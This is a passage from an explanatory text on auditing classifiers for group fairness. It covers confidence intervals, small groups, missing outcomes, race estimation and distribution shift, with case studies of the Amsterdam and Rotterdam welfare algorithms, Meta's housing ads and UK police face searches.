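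For certification, Cherian and Candès compared Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as high-risk. With 90% confidence, the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher among the Black defendants. This is compatible with the higher false positive rates, since Chouldechova's identity shows that a group with a higher base rate can have both a higher predictive value and a higher false positive rate. When they constructed intervals for 58 groups at once, the results supported the developer's claim of equal predictive values for several Black subgroups but not all of them.

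The guarantees apply to large samples. In one simulation, the chance of issuing any false certificate was supposed to be at most 10%, but the actual rate was 17% with 400 records and 9.5% with 1,600. In another, the method certified only 15% of the groups it should have when it had 100 records, but 71% when it had 1,600. On Californian income data with 89 groups, at most 4.5% of flags were false on average, against a limit of 10%.

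An auditor can also combine flagging with a search over an unlimited number of groups. Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the held-out data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them, so that the auditor doesn't confirm a chance pattern on the same records where it first appeared.

### Replacing a fixed cut-off

Many auditors report a violation when a gap exceeds a cut-off such as 10 points, regardless of group size. Ferrara and colleagues compared this rule with their size-adaptive test, which uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones. They trained boosted trees on 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS and tested demographic parity for groups based on race, age and sex. These attributes define 89 groups on Adult and 83 on COMPAS, including a few empty ones.

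The 10-point cut-off and the size-adaptive test disagreed in both directions. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded 10 points on every split, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In another, the gap exceeded the cut-off on about half the splits, while the size-adaptive test never detected a violation. On Adult, one large group had a gap below 10 points that was still clearly different from zero.

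The next table compares the two kinds of interval for four groups on Adult. A negative gap means the classifier predicts high incomes less often for the group than for everyone else.

| Group | People | Normal 95% interval, points | Bayesian 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
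| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The normal interval for the two girls is far too narrow, because the classifier predicted a high income for neither of them and the formula gives a rate of zero no uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling two negative predictions produces only negative predictions. Cherian and Candès reduce this problem by relying partly on the variation in the whole population when a group is small.

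The choice of interval changed only a small share of the verdicts. Across all 20 splits of Adult, the size-adaptive test found 1,097 violations, or about 55 groups per split. When Ferrara and colleagues used the normal approximation for every group with at least one person in each combination of group and decision, the total rose to 1,159.

Their test has two weaknesses for a practical audit. It checks whether the gap is zero, so it reports a violation for the large Adult group even if the law or the bank's policy permits a gap of 10 points. It also tests each group separately at the 5% level, which would produce four or five false alarms on average if all 89 groups were treated equally. An auditor could address both by testing whether each gap exceeds the permitted size and then applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

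### Groups with almost no members

For a very small group, the data often can't show whether the classifier is fair. Suppose a classifier must be right about at least 70% of each group, and a group has 20 members. In an exact test at the 5% level, 18 or more correct decisions show that the classifier meets the standard, 10 or fewer show that it doesn't, and anything from 11 to 17 is inconclusive.

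The verdict then depends on the burden of proof and adds no evidence about how the classifier treats the group. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who would pass the classifier because no violation has been proved, and a "pessimist", who would fail it because compliance has not been proved.

With even fewer people, some conclusions become impossible. An audit can show that the classifier meets the 70% standard only if the group has at least nine members, and in a group of nine, all must be judged correctly. It can show that the classifier falls short with as few as three members, if all are judged wrongly. With one or two members, it can show neither. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the smallest gap that an audit can detect in a group of a given size.

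Some groups have no members in the data. The COMPAS experiments included no Asian or Native American women under 25, so an audit could not measure how the classifier treats them. If an auditor lists only the violations, these groups will look as safe as groups with thousands of members and no violation. The report should list untested and unresolved groups separately.

The auditor can try to collect more data or merge similar groups. Merging requires a good reason to expect that the classifier treats the groups similarly, because merging Black women with white women would hide the problem in the opening example. It also helps to examine individual decisions. If a bank wrongly refused loans to both members of a group, it harmed those two people, even if two cases are little evidence about how it will treat future applicants.

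Developers face the same uncertainty when they train a model to be fair to small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a penalty that mainly targets gaps larger than chance could easily explain. On German Credit, with 32 groups of about 16 people each, this kept the log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, at about 0.53. Without the allowance for chance, a strong penalty raised the log loss to 0.69, about what a model would get by giving everyone a probability of 50%. As the paper acknowledges, the allowance may also leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

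## When the audit data do not match the people being judged

The tests above assume that the auditor has a random sample of the people the classifier judges, and knows each person's group, decision and true outcome. Real records often lack the outcomes or the groups. Some cover different people from those the classifier now judges, or come from a model the company has since replaced. A larger sample reduces sampling error but corrects none of these problems, so an auditor with a million unsuitable records may get a wrong estimate with a very narrow confidence interval.

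### Outcomes that nobody observed

In the loan example, the bank learns whether its 90 borrowers repay, but not what the 110 people it refused would have done.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, defaulted | 9 | 6 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 46 | 64 |

These records are enough to check demographic parity, but not equal opportunity. If everyone the bank refused in group A would have defaulted, the group's true positive rate is 100%. If they would all have repaid, it is 49%. Group B's rate could be anything from 32% to 100%, so the gap could be as large as 51 points in group B's favour or 68 points in group A's. Leaving out the people with unknown outcomes is worse, because everyone who remains got a loan, so both true positive rates are 100% and the gap is always zero.

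Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, study audits in which the bank lends to some of the people it would normally refuse and sees whether they repay. They start from the identity

true positive rate = (share of the group approved and repaid) / (share of the group who would repay)

The bank's records give the top of the fraction, which is 45% for group A and 30% for group B. The only missing number is the base rate, the share of each group that would repay. If test loans show that it is 60% for group A and 40% for group B, the true positive rate is 75% for both groups.

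In Das and colleagues' cost model, a bank making test loans pays a fixed fee for each refused applicant's file and loses a further amount only if the borrower defaults. In the example, 85 of the 110 refused applicants would default. If each file costs $50 and each default $5,000, testing all 110 would cost $430,500, almost all of it from defaults.

The simplest method gives test loans to all refused applicants until the auditor has seen enough people with each combination of group and outcome. If group B makes up 5% of refused applicants, the bank makes about 19 test loans to group A for each one to group B. Das and colleagues avoid this with RS-Audit, an algorithm that tests only people from the group whose base rate it is currently estimating. They prove that without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better in the worst case.

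In simulated audits on Adult and a law school dataset, RS-Audit cost about half as much as the simple method. However, most lenders have too little data to get its formal guarantee. RS-Audit would need data on about 1.3 million people with each combination of group and outcome to distinguish a classifier within the tolerance from one more than 5 points above it, with a 5% chance of error. The simulations stopped at between 5 and 1,000 people per combination.

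Das and colleagues also offer a method that requires fewer defaults when the data have a known shape. If the features of repayers in each group follow a bell curve, for example, the auditor can infer the whole curve from the part that approved repayers show. The auditor then makes a few test loans to refused applicants and uses the features of the others to estimate how many of them would repay. A more precise audit doesn't require more defaults. On Adult, the method gave the right verdict in every run, although the researchers had not checked that the data fitted its assumptions. A bank should still be cautious, because it refused these applicants for looking different from the people it approved, and its records can't confirm that the curve continues as assumed.

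The cost model includes only the bank's losses. A borrower who defaults on a test loan may also end up in debt with a damaged credit record, and testing a detention classifier would mean releasing people it labels dangerous. If test decisions aren't acceptable, the auditor can still report the range of possible gaps.

### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Suppose an audit covers 100 qualified people from each group, and an employer's classifier selects 80 from group A and 60 from group B, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. The auditor uses managers' ratings to identify qualified people, but the managers wrongly rated 25 of the 100 in group B as unqualified.

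If the classifier rejects all 25, the auditor sees 75 qualified people in group B, of whom the classifier selected 60. The measured rate is 80%, so the auditor finds no gap. If the managers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the classifier will select about 15 of the 25. The measured rate is about 45 out of 75, or 60%, so the auditor finds the gap.

A classifier trained on the same managers' ratings is likely to repeat their mistakes, so the audit could easily miss the gap. More ratings from the same managers won't help. The employer could instead ask new assessors to rate a random sample of people, including some the classifier rejected, without telling the assessors anyone's group or previous rating.

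### Guessing people's groups

US credit card and car loan companies generally can't require applicants to state their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures for both. Suppose people with a certain surname are split evenly between groups A and B, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. BISG then gives a 75% probability that the applicant belongs to group B. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in a car loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

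*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how such estimates can distort a fairness gap even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. An auditor who knows only people's addresses could assign everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood. The table compares this with a weighted method, which counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. The top two rows are examples from the paper, and the third is a variation. Gaps are in percentage points.

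| Approval rates in rich area (A / B) | Approval rates in poor area (A / B) | True gap | Gap with assigned groups | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning groups exaggerates the gap in all three rows. Living in the rich area makes people more likely to get a loan, and the auditor counts members of group B who live there as members of group A. The opposite happens in the poor area.

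The weighted method is exact if neighbours from different groups have the same approval rate. Otherwise, its error in a group's approval rate is

−(average covariance within neighbourhoods between group membership and approval) / (group's share of the population)

In the bottom row, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Each group is half the population, so the error in each group's rate is 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. Group A's rate comes out too low by that amount and group B's too high, which reduces the gap from 30 points to about 22.

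Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' self-reported race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant to a group overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the bottom row of the table.

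The size of the overstatement depended on an arbitrary cutoff, the probability above which the researchers assigned an applicant a race. A 90% cutoff left out 63% of applicants and gave a larger overstatement than a 50% cutoff, which left out 6.5%. Both methods' estimates are too high in the middle row of the table, so the two cannot be relied on as an upper and a lower limit.

The weighted method is more reliable for auditing an algorithm than for auditing a human decision maker. A classifier gives people with the same features the same decision, whatever their group. If the auditor estimates group membership from all the features the classifier uses, the covariance is therefore zero, and the weighted gap in approval rates is correct apart from sampling error. To make these estimates, the auditor needs another dataset that contains both the features and people's groups.

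### When the data give only a range

If people with the same name and address may have different chances of approval depending on their group, the data usually can't determine the gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. If a is group A's share of a neighbourhood and r is the approval rate there, the share of residents who are both approved and in group A must be between

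max(0, a + r − 1) and min(a, r)

In the bottom row of the table, the bank approves 77 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood. Of those 100 people, 70 belong to group A, so between 47 and 70 members of group A have loans there. In the poor neighbourhood, the bank approves 23 people, so between 0 and 23 members of group A have loans. Across both neighbourhoods, group A's approval rate is between 47% and 93%. The bank approves 100 people in total, so group B's rate is 53% if group A's is 47%, and 7% if group A's is 93%. The gap could be anything from 6 points in group B's favour to 86 points in group A's.

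For the middle row, the range is from −14 to 94 points. For the top row, it is a single value, 40 points, because the address determines the decision. Only an additional assumption or information that better predicts people's groups or outcomes can narrow these ranges; more applicants from the same neighbourhoods would not.

Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race. The ranges for the approval-rate gap between one race and the rest were all wide and included zero. When they assumed that the relationship between race and approval was similar for people with similar incomes, the income data suggested that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. They still couldn't tell how large any difference was.

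The results were more informative for an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The data covered 4,891 patients. Two genes that affect the right dose are also strongly correlated with race, so they were good substitutes for the missing data on race. The genetic data showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. Even with added data on patients' other medications, it remained unclear whether the algorithm was less likely to do so for White or Black patients.

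### Searching without group data

An auditor can also look for any set of people the classifier treats unusually badly, then find out who they are. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on a rule that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023. The agency wanted to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents in order to get a larger grant, and its rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

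The search starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it takes the cluster in which high-risk labels vary the most and splits it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics. The researchers used 80% of the data to form the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the clusters differed in their rates of high-risk labels, correcting for multiple tests. For 214,599 students from 2014, the search produced three clusters.

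| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters alone are weak evidence of discrimination. The search grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their risk scores, so it was very likely to find clusters with different rates even if none of the characteristics had been related to migration background. The evidence for that relationship came from Statistics Netherlands, which supplied the number of students with a non-European background for each combination of characteristics. Holstege and colleagues accept that the search can't establish discrimination and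 describe it as a starting point for human experts.

The same official figures allow a more direct audit. Applying the weighted method to the three clusters gives high-risk rates of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for other students. Weighting each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance separately would give nearly the exact gap, because the agency's rule used only those three factors. An agency that can get totals like these from a statistics office can therefore measure the gap without knowing any individual's background.

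The audit was also missing outcomes, because the agency had checked the claims of only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared the rates of high-risk labels and did not try to compare error rates.

### A different population

A fairness gap can appear even if the classifier and its treatment of each kind of person stay the same. Suppose a bank's classifier has a true positive rate of 90% for employees and 50% for self-employed people, whatever their group. In the city where the bank audited it, 62.5% of the qualified applicants in each group are employees, so both groups have a true positive rate of 75%. In a second city, employees are still 62.5% of the qualified applicants in group A but only 25% in group B. Group B's true positive rate there is 60%, which is 15 points below group A's.

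If the auditor knows the mix of applicants in the second city, they can predict this gap by giving self-employed members of group B more weight in the old data. This works only if the true positive rates for employees and self-employed people are the same in both cities. If a local recession has changed which self-employed people can repay, reweighting will give the wrong answer.

The auditor can look for such changes with a conditional independence test. Here, it would check whether repayment rates differ between the cities among people in the same group who do the same type of work. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used tests of this kind in two medical applications. The tests helped explain why fairness did not carry over to new data. Some of the real shifts were more complex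 than researchers often assume. For example, a correction designed for a change in patients' ages may not help if doctors also diagnose the condition differently.

Researchers can use US census data to study shifts between places and over time. *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced prediction tasks based on these data and reported experiments on both kinds of shift. *ShapShift* (2026) counts 255 combinations of place and year, covering the 50 states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, which give 32,385 possible pairs for each task. It uses a sample of these pairs to test a method that explains why a model's average prediction changes. An auditor could apply the same idea to each protected group separately, because a fairness gap changes when the groups' averages move by different amounts.

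The Californian experiment described earlier is a single case, so it can't show how often fairness fails to carry over. The next section discusses Amsterdam's welfare pilot, a case from actual use.

### Training for many possible populations

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) try to prevent the problem during training. An existing fairness method had produced a classifier with a demographic parity gap of at most 2 points on the COMPAS training data. They raised the gap to at least 20 points by reweighting the records. The distribution of each feature on its own barely changed, so comparing the ages or criminal records of the two populations would not have given much warning.

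The training method is a game like the one in the reductions approach, but the opponent also chooses the weights on the records. In each round, the opponent looks for the weights that produce the largest gap, and the learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it. Training produces a randomised classifier. In theory, if the target gap is ε, this classifier's gap is at most 2ε for every possible weighting of the training records.

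This guarantee is too strong to be useful. One weighting puts all of group A's weight on a single approved person and all of group B's weight on a single refused person, which gives a gap of 100 points. To keep the gap small under every weighting, a classifier has to give almost everyone the same decision. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of people who are missing from the training data, since reweighting can't add them.

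In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues used milder changes, limiting how much each record's weight could change and keeping the groups' shares fixed. On most of the four datasets, their classifiers' gaps grew more slowly than those of other fairness methods as the permitted change increased. Accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 5% to 10%. Without reweighting, their classifiers were about as fair as the others on three of the datasets.

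Even these tests say little about realistic shifts. For demographic parity and yes-or-no decisions, if each weight can change by a proportion s, the opponent can increase the gap by

s × [min(r_A, 1 − r_A) + min(r_B, 1 − r_B)]

where r_A and r_B are the groups' approval rates. If a bank approves half of each group and s is 20%, the opponent can always turn a gap of zero into one of 20 points, no matter which people the bank approves. A bank could do better on this test by approving almost everybody or almost nobody. A more useful test would allow only changes the bank might actually encounter, such as a doubling of the share of self-employed applicants.

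### When the company changes the model

A new model can make an audit out of date even if the population stays the same. The demographic parity gap depends only on each group's approval rate, so it can stay the same even when the two models disagree about many individuals. Suppose that, in each of two groups, the new model refuses ten people whom the old model approved and approves ten whom it refused. This changes 40 decisions but leaves the gap the same. If the new model instead only refuses five more of the 100 people in group B, the gap changes by 5 percentage points.

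If an update changes a proportion c_A of decisions in group A and c_B in group B, the gap can change by at most c_A + c_B. The auditor can estimate both proportions by running the old and new models on the same applicants, without knowing whether any of them would repay. If the old gap plus this maximum change is within the tolerance, the updated classifier still passes. If not, the auditor has to calculate the new gap.

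*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes a way to approve updates in advance. The company declares which models it may switch to, such as random forests of a certain size. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from its decisions on a sample of people, then looks for models in the declared class with nearly the same gap. The paper calls these models the prospect class. Unlike the updates covered by Yan and Zhang's guarantee, these models can make different decisions from the current model about the people in the audit.

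The required sample grows slowly with the number of declared models. Covering a million models instead of a thousand takes less than twice as many people. For infinite classes, such as all linear rules, the paper defines a measure of complexity that ignores differences between models when they don't affect the gap. For example, a linear rule can approve or refuse three people in eight ways, but if two belong to one group and the third to another, these eight ways produce only five different gaps. The auditor can reliably find a suitable model only if this measure of complexity is finite. If the class is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions on any number of people, no sample is large enough, because the class will always contain models with the right gap in the sample and a different gap in the population. A company therefore can't get advance approval for any model it may build.

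In experiments on COMPAS and a student dataset, the original model was a logistic regression and the planned replacements were neural networks or random forests. The paper's table for samples of 1,000 people shows errors in the estimated gap of 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data, although the paper states that the error stayed below half a point. An error of 2.3 points could easily change the verdict for a model whose gap is close to a 5-point tolerance.

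The prospect class also doesn't quite meet a regulator's needs, because every model in it has about the same gap as the original model. If the original has an 18-point gap, a fairer replacement falls outside the class. To keep a pass valid, the auditor should instead look for all the declared models whose gap is within the tolerance.

Approval in advance also assumes that the population stays the same. Companies often update a model because their market has changed, so the sample behind the approval may be out of date by the time they use the new model. The auditor then needs the new model's decisions on current applicants, and can use the betting test described earlier to check them as they arrive.

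## Deployed systems whose fairness was measured in use

Few operators publish a fairness gap measured on the people their system judges. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are rare. Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented exception because the city measured the gap before and during a live pilot and gave journalists the results.

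### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a classifier that would make this decision instead. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender or nationality, but the designers knew that the features they used could be correlated with both.

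The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The city's fairness criterion required the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in every group, which would spread needless investigations evenly. Here are the first model's results by nationality.

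| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's criterion) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The gap was 4 points on the city's criterion and 18 points in the false positive rate. The gap is reversed in the last row, where a flag was more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. These rates imply that 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. Because these base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that the measures cannot all be equal across the two groups unless the model is perfect.

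The city's criterion is easier to measure than a false positive rate because it requires outcomes only for people the model flags, and investigators look at those applications anyway. A false positive rate also requires outcomes for people nobody investigated. But the criterion divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the size of the whole group, as Cooper and colleagues did, so a model can meet it and still have different false positive rates for the two groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

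The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which operators rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

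### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to close the nationality gap by reweighting the training records. It gave more weight to Western applicants labelled "worth investigating" and to non-Western applicants without that label, and less weight to everyone else. The invented example below uses the standard weights, which make the label equally common in both groups.

| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
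|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality. This doesn't guarantee that the model will wrongly flag the same share of each group, so the developer has to count the decisions afterwards, as with a surrogate constraint.

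The new model, Smart Check, wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city wrote in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The two nationality groups now differed more in how often a flag was wrong. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice this wider gap because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

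*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a related problem in simulated data, where reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. It adds that reweighting may correct a harm when the labels undercount a group's cases. The worry in Amsterdam was that investigators had overcounted cases among migrants. If they had, reweighting would adjust the model in the right direction, but the size of the adjustment would depend on the labels, not on how wrong they are.

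### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the city dates the start of the pilot to April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the test of the first model. In November the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

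Chance could explain part of this. The 22% is a ratio, and its uncertainty depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The next table shows the gap for three possible rates, assuming 800 men and 800 women.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 | −0.9 to 5.3 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 | 0.3 to 8.5 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |

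If the model wrongly flagged fewer than about 18% of men, the interval includes zero. The city also supplied results for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by citizenship and parenthood. Eight independent tests of a perfectly fair model would wrongly indicate unfairness at least once about a third of the time, though these tests aren't fully independent because some of the divisions overlap.

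The data from before the pilot may also, by chance, have exaggerated the first model's nationality gap. A correction just strong enough to close the gap in those data would then overshoot on new applicants and reverse the gap. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city hadn't tried to correct that one.

### Explanations other than chance

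The applicants may have changed, since more than a year separated the two sets of applications. Reweighting works through features that serve as proxies for nationality. If those features were related to nationality differently by 2023, the same correction could be too strong or too weak.

The labels may have changed as well. In the earlier test, staff re-examined applications knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants, while in the pilot they handled live cases. A false positive is a flag that the staff disagreed with, so a stricter or looser standard would change the measured gap even if the model stayed the same. The pilot gaps ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which points to the labels as a possible cause. If the staff who checked flagged applications found fewer problems among women and Dutch nationals, any screening method would seem to flag those groups wrongly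 more often.

The threshold was probably too low. A score of 0.56 means slightly better than even odds in data where half the cases are worth investigating. If only 7% of applicants are worth investigating and the features are equally informative, the same score means a chance of about 9%. An application would need a score of 0.93 to reach even odds.

Lighthouse Reports think a higher threshold would easily fix the excess of flags, but they find the reversed gap harder to explain. The threshold could also have contributed to the reversal. Suppose men and women have the same average score, but men's scores are more spread out. A threshold above the average then flags more men, and a threshold below it flags more women.

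### What the city and the journalists disagree about

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, however, found mostly that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigated application warranted investigation barely changed.

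The accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. The city's register entry says an employee checked only the applications that the model flagged. If so, nobody would know which other applications a caseworker would have flagged, and any claim that the model did better would rest on an older baseline.

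Outsiders can't easily settle this. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

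The city ended the project because it could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have done that, and this one was too small to meet even a much looser standard. With 800 men and 800 women, about 20% of them wrongly flagged, the pilot would have had only a 40% chance of showing that the error rates for men and women were within 5 percentage points of each other, even if the model's true rates were equal. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing.

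Stopping did not remove the unfairness. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions had shown gaps in the same direction as the pilot's.

### Rotterdam measured later

Rotterdam did not run a comparable test before launch. From 2017, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a risk score and selected about 1,000 a year for investigation. The score was based on 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model's code included a script to check whether groups defined by gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script.

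Rotterdam says it changed the model's variables four times and suspended the model in 2021, after its own assessments found bias that it could not eliminate. The Pulitzer Center attributes the suspension to external auditors, who warned that some of the data could produce biased results. In both accounts, the model had been in use for years by then, whereas Amsterdam ran its first bias test before its own model affected anyone.

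Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it in two ways. The first test compared the groups as they were in the training data, counting anyone with a score in the top 10% as high risk. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be counted as high risk. The second test made two copies of the data, one with everyone recorded as a man and the other with everyone recorded as a woman, and compared each person's two scores. The scores differed by almost 0.02 on average, about twice the difference between real men and women, so other characteristics must have partly offset the effect of gender. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch.

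These results concern demographic parity only. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes, so Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often. Age influenced the score more than any other variable, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The city itself was in a better position to measure error rates because it investigated some recipients chosen at random. It found some kind of irregularity in about 21% of these cases. A random sample includes people the model would not have flagged, which solves the problem of missing outcomes described earlier. Rotterdam could have estimated both error rates for each group by scoring everyone in this sample.

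van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have spotted the bias before launch by examining the variables, which included motherhood, partner history and enrolment in language courses. This would have been cheap, and a good reason for suspicion. It would not have shown the size of a gap, or even always its direction. In artificial records that Lighthouse Reports generated to resemble the training data, men were slightly more likely than women to get a high score, even though being female raised a person's score.

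### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In June 2022 Meta settled a US lawsuit over discrimination in housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. It also built a Variance Reduction System to make delivery more even, and in January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for the system.

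The criterion compares the eligible audience for each advertisement with the audience that saw it. The variance is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 60% of the actual audience, the variance by sex is 10%. The targets set what share of advertisements must have a variance of at most 10%, and what share must have a variance of at most 5%. There are separate targets for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity.

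For a reporting period that began on 1 September, Meta reported a variance by estimated race or ethnicity of at most 10% for 81.3% of advertisements, and at most 5% for 58.8%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's calculations and obtained the same figures. Both shares were slightly above what appear to be the targets for that period, 80.1% and 56.8%.

Guidehouse confirmed the arithmetic more than the underlying data. It used a dataset supplied by Meta and had no disaggregated records for the period, so it created synthetic data for additional analysis. For the first reporting period, it used synthetic data to study how the results depended on the probability thresholds in BISG, which estimates race from names and addresses. The choice of threshold can change a measured gap considerably, as the mortgage data showed.

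A variance of 10% also allows large differences. In the example with 60% women, an eligible man sees the advertisement 67% as often as an eligible woman, which would fail the four-fifths rule. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience, Meta could show the advertisement to none of its members without exceeding a variance of 10%. Almost a fifth of the advertisements in that period exceeded even this limit for race or ethnicity.

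Meta remained under regular review after the agreement, and Justice Department officials said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

### Face searches by UK police

British police forces can use software to compare a suspect's photograph with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the government. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search returns a match when the person is not in the database. At a low threshold setting, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

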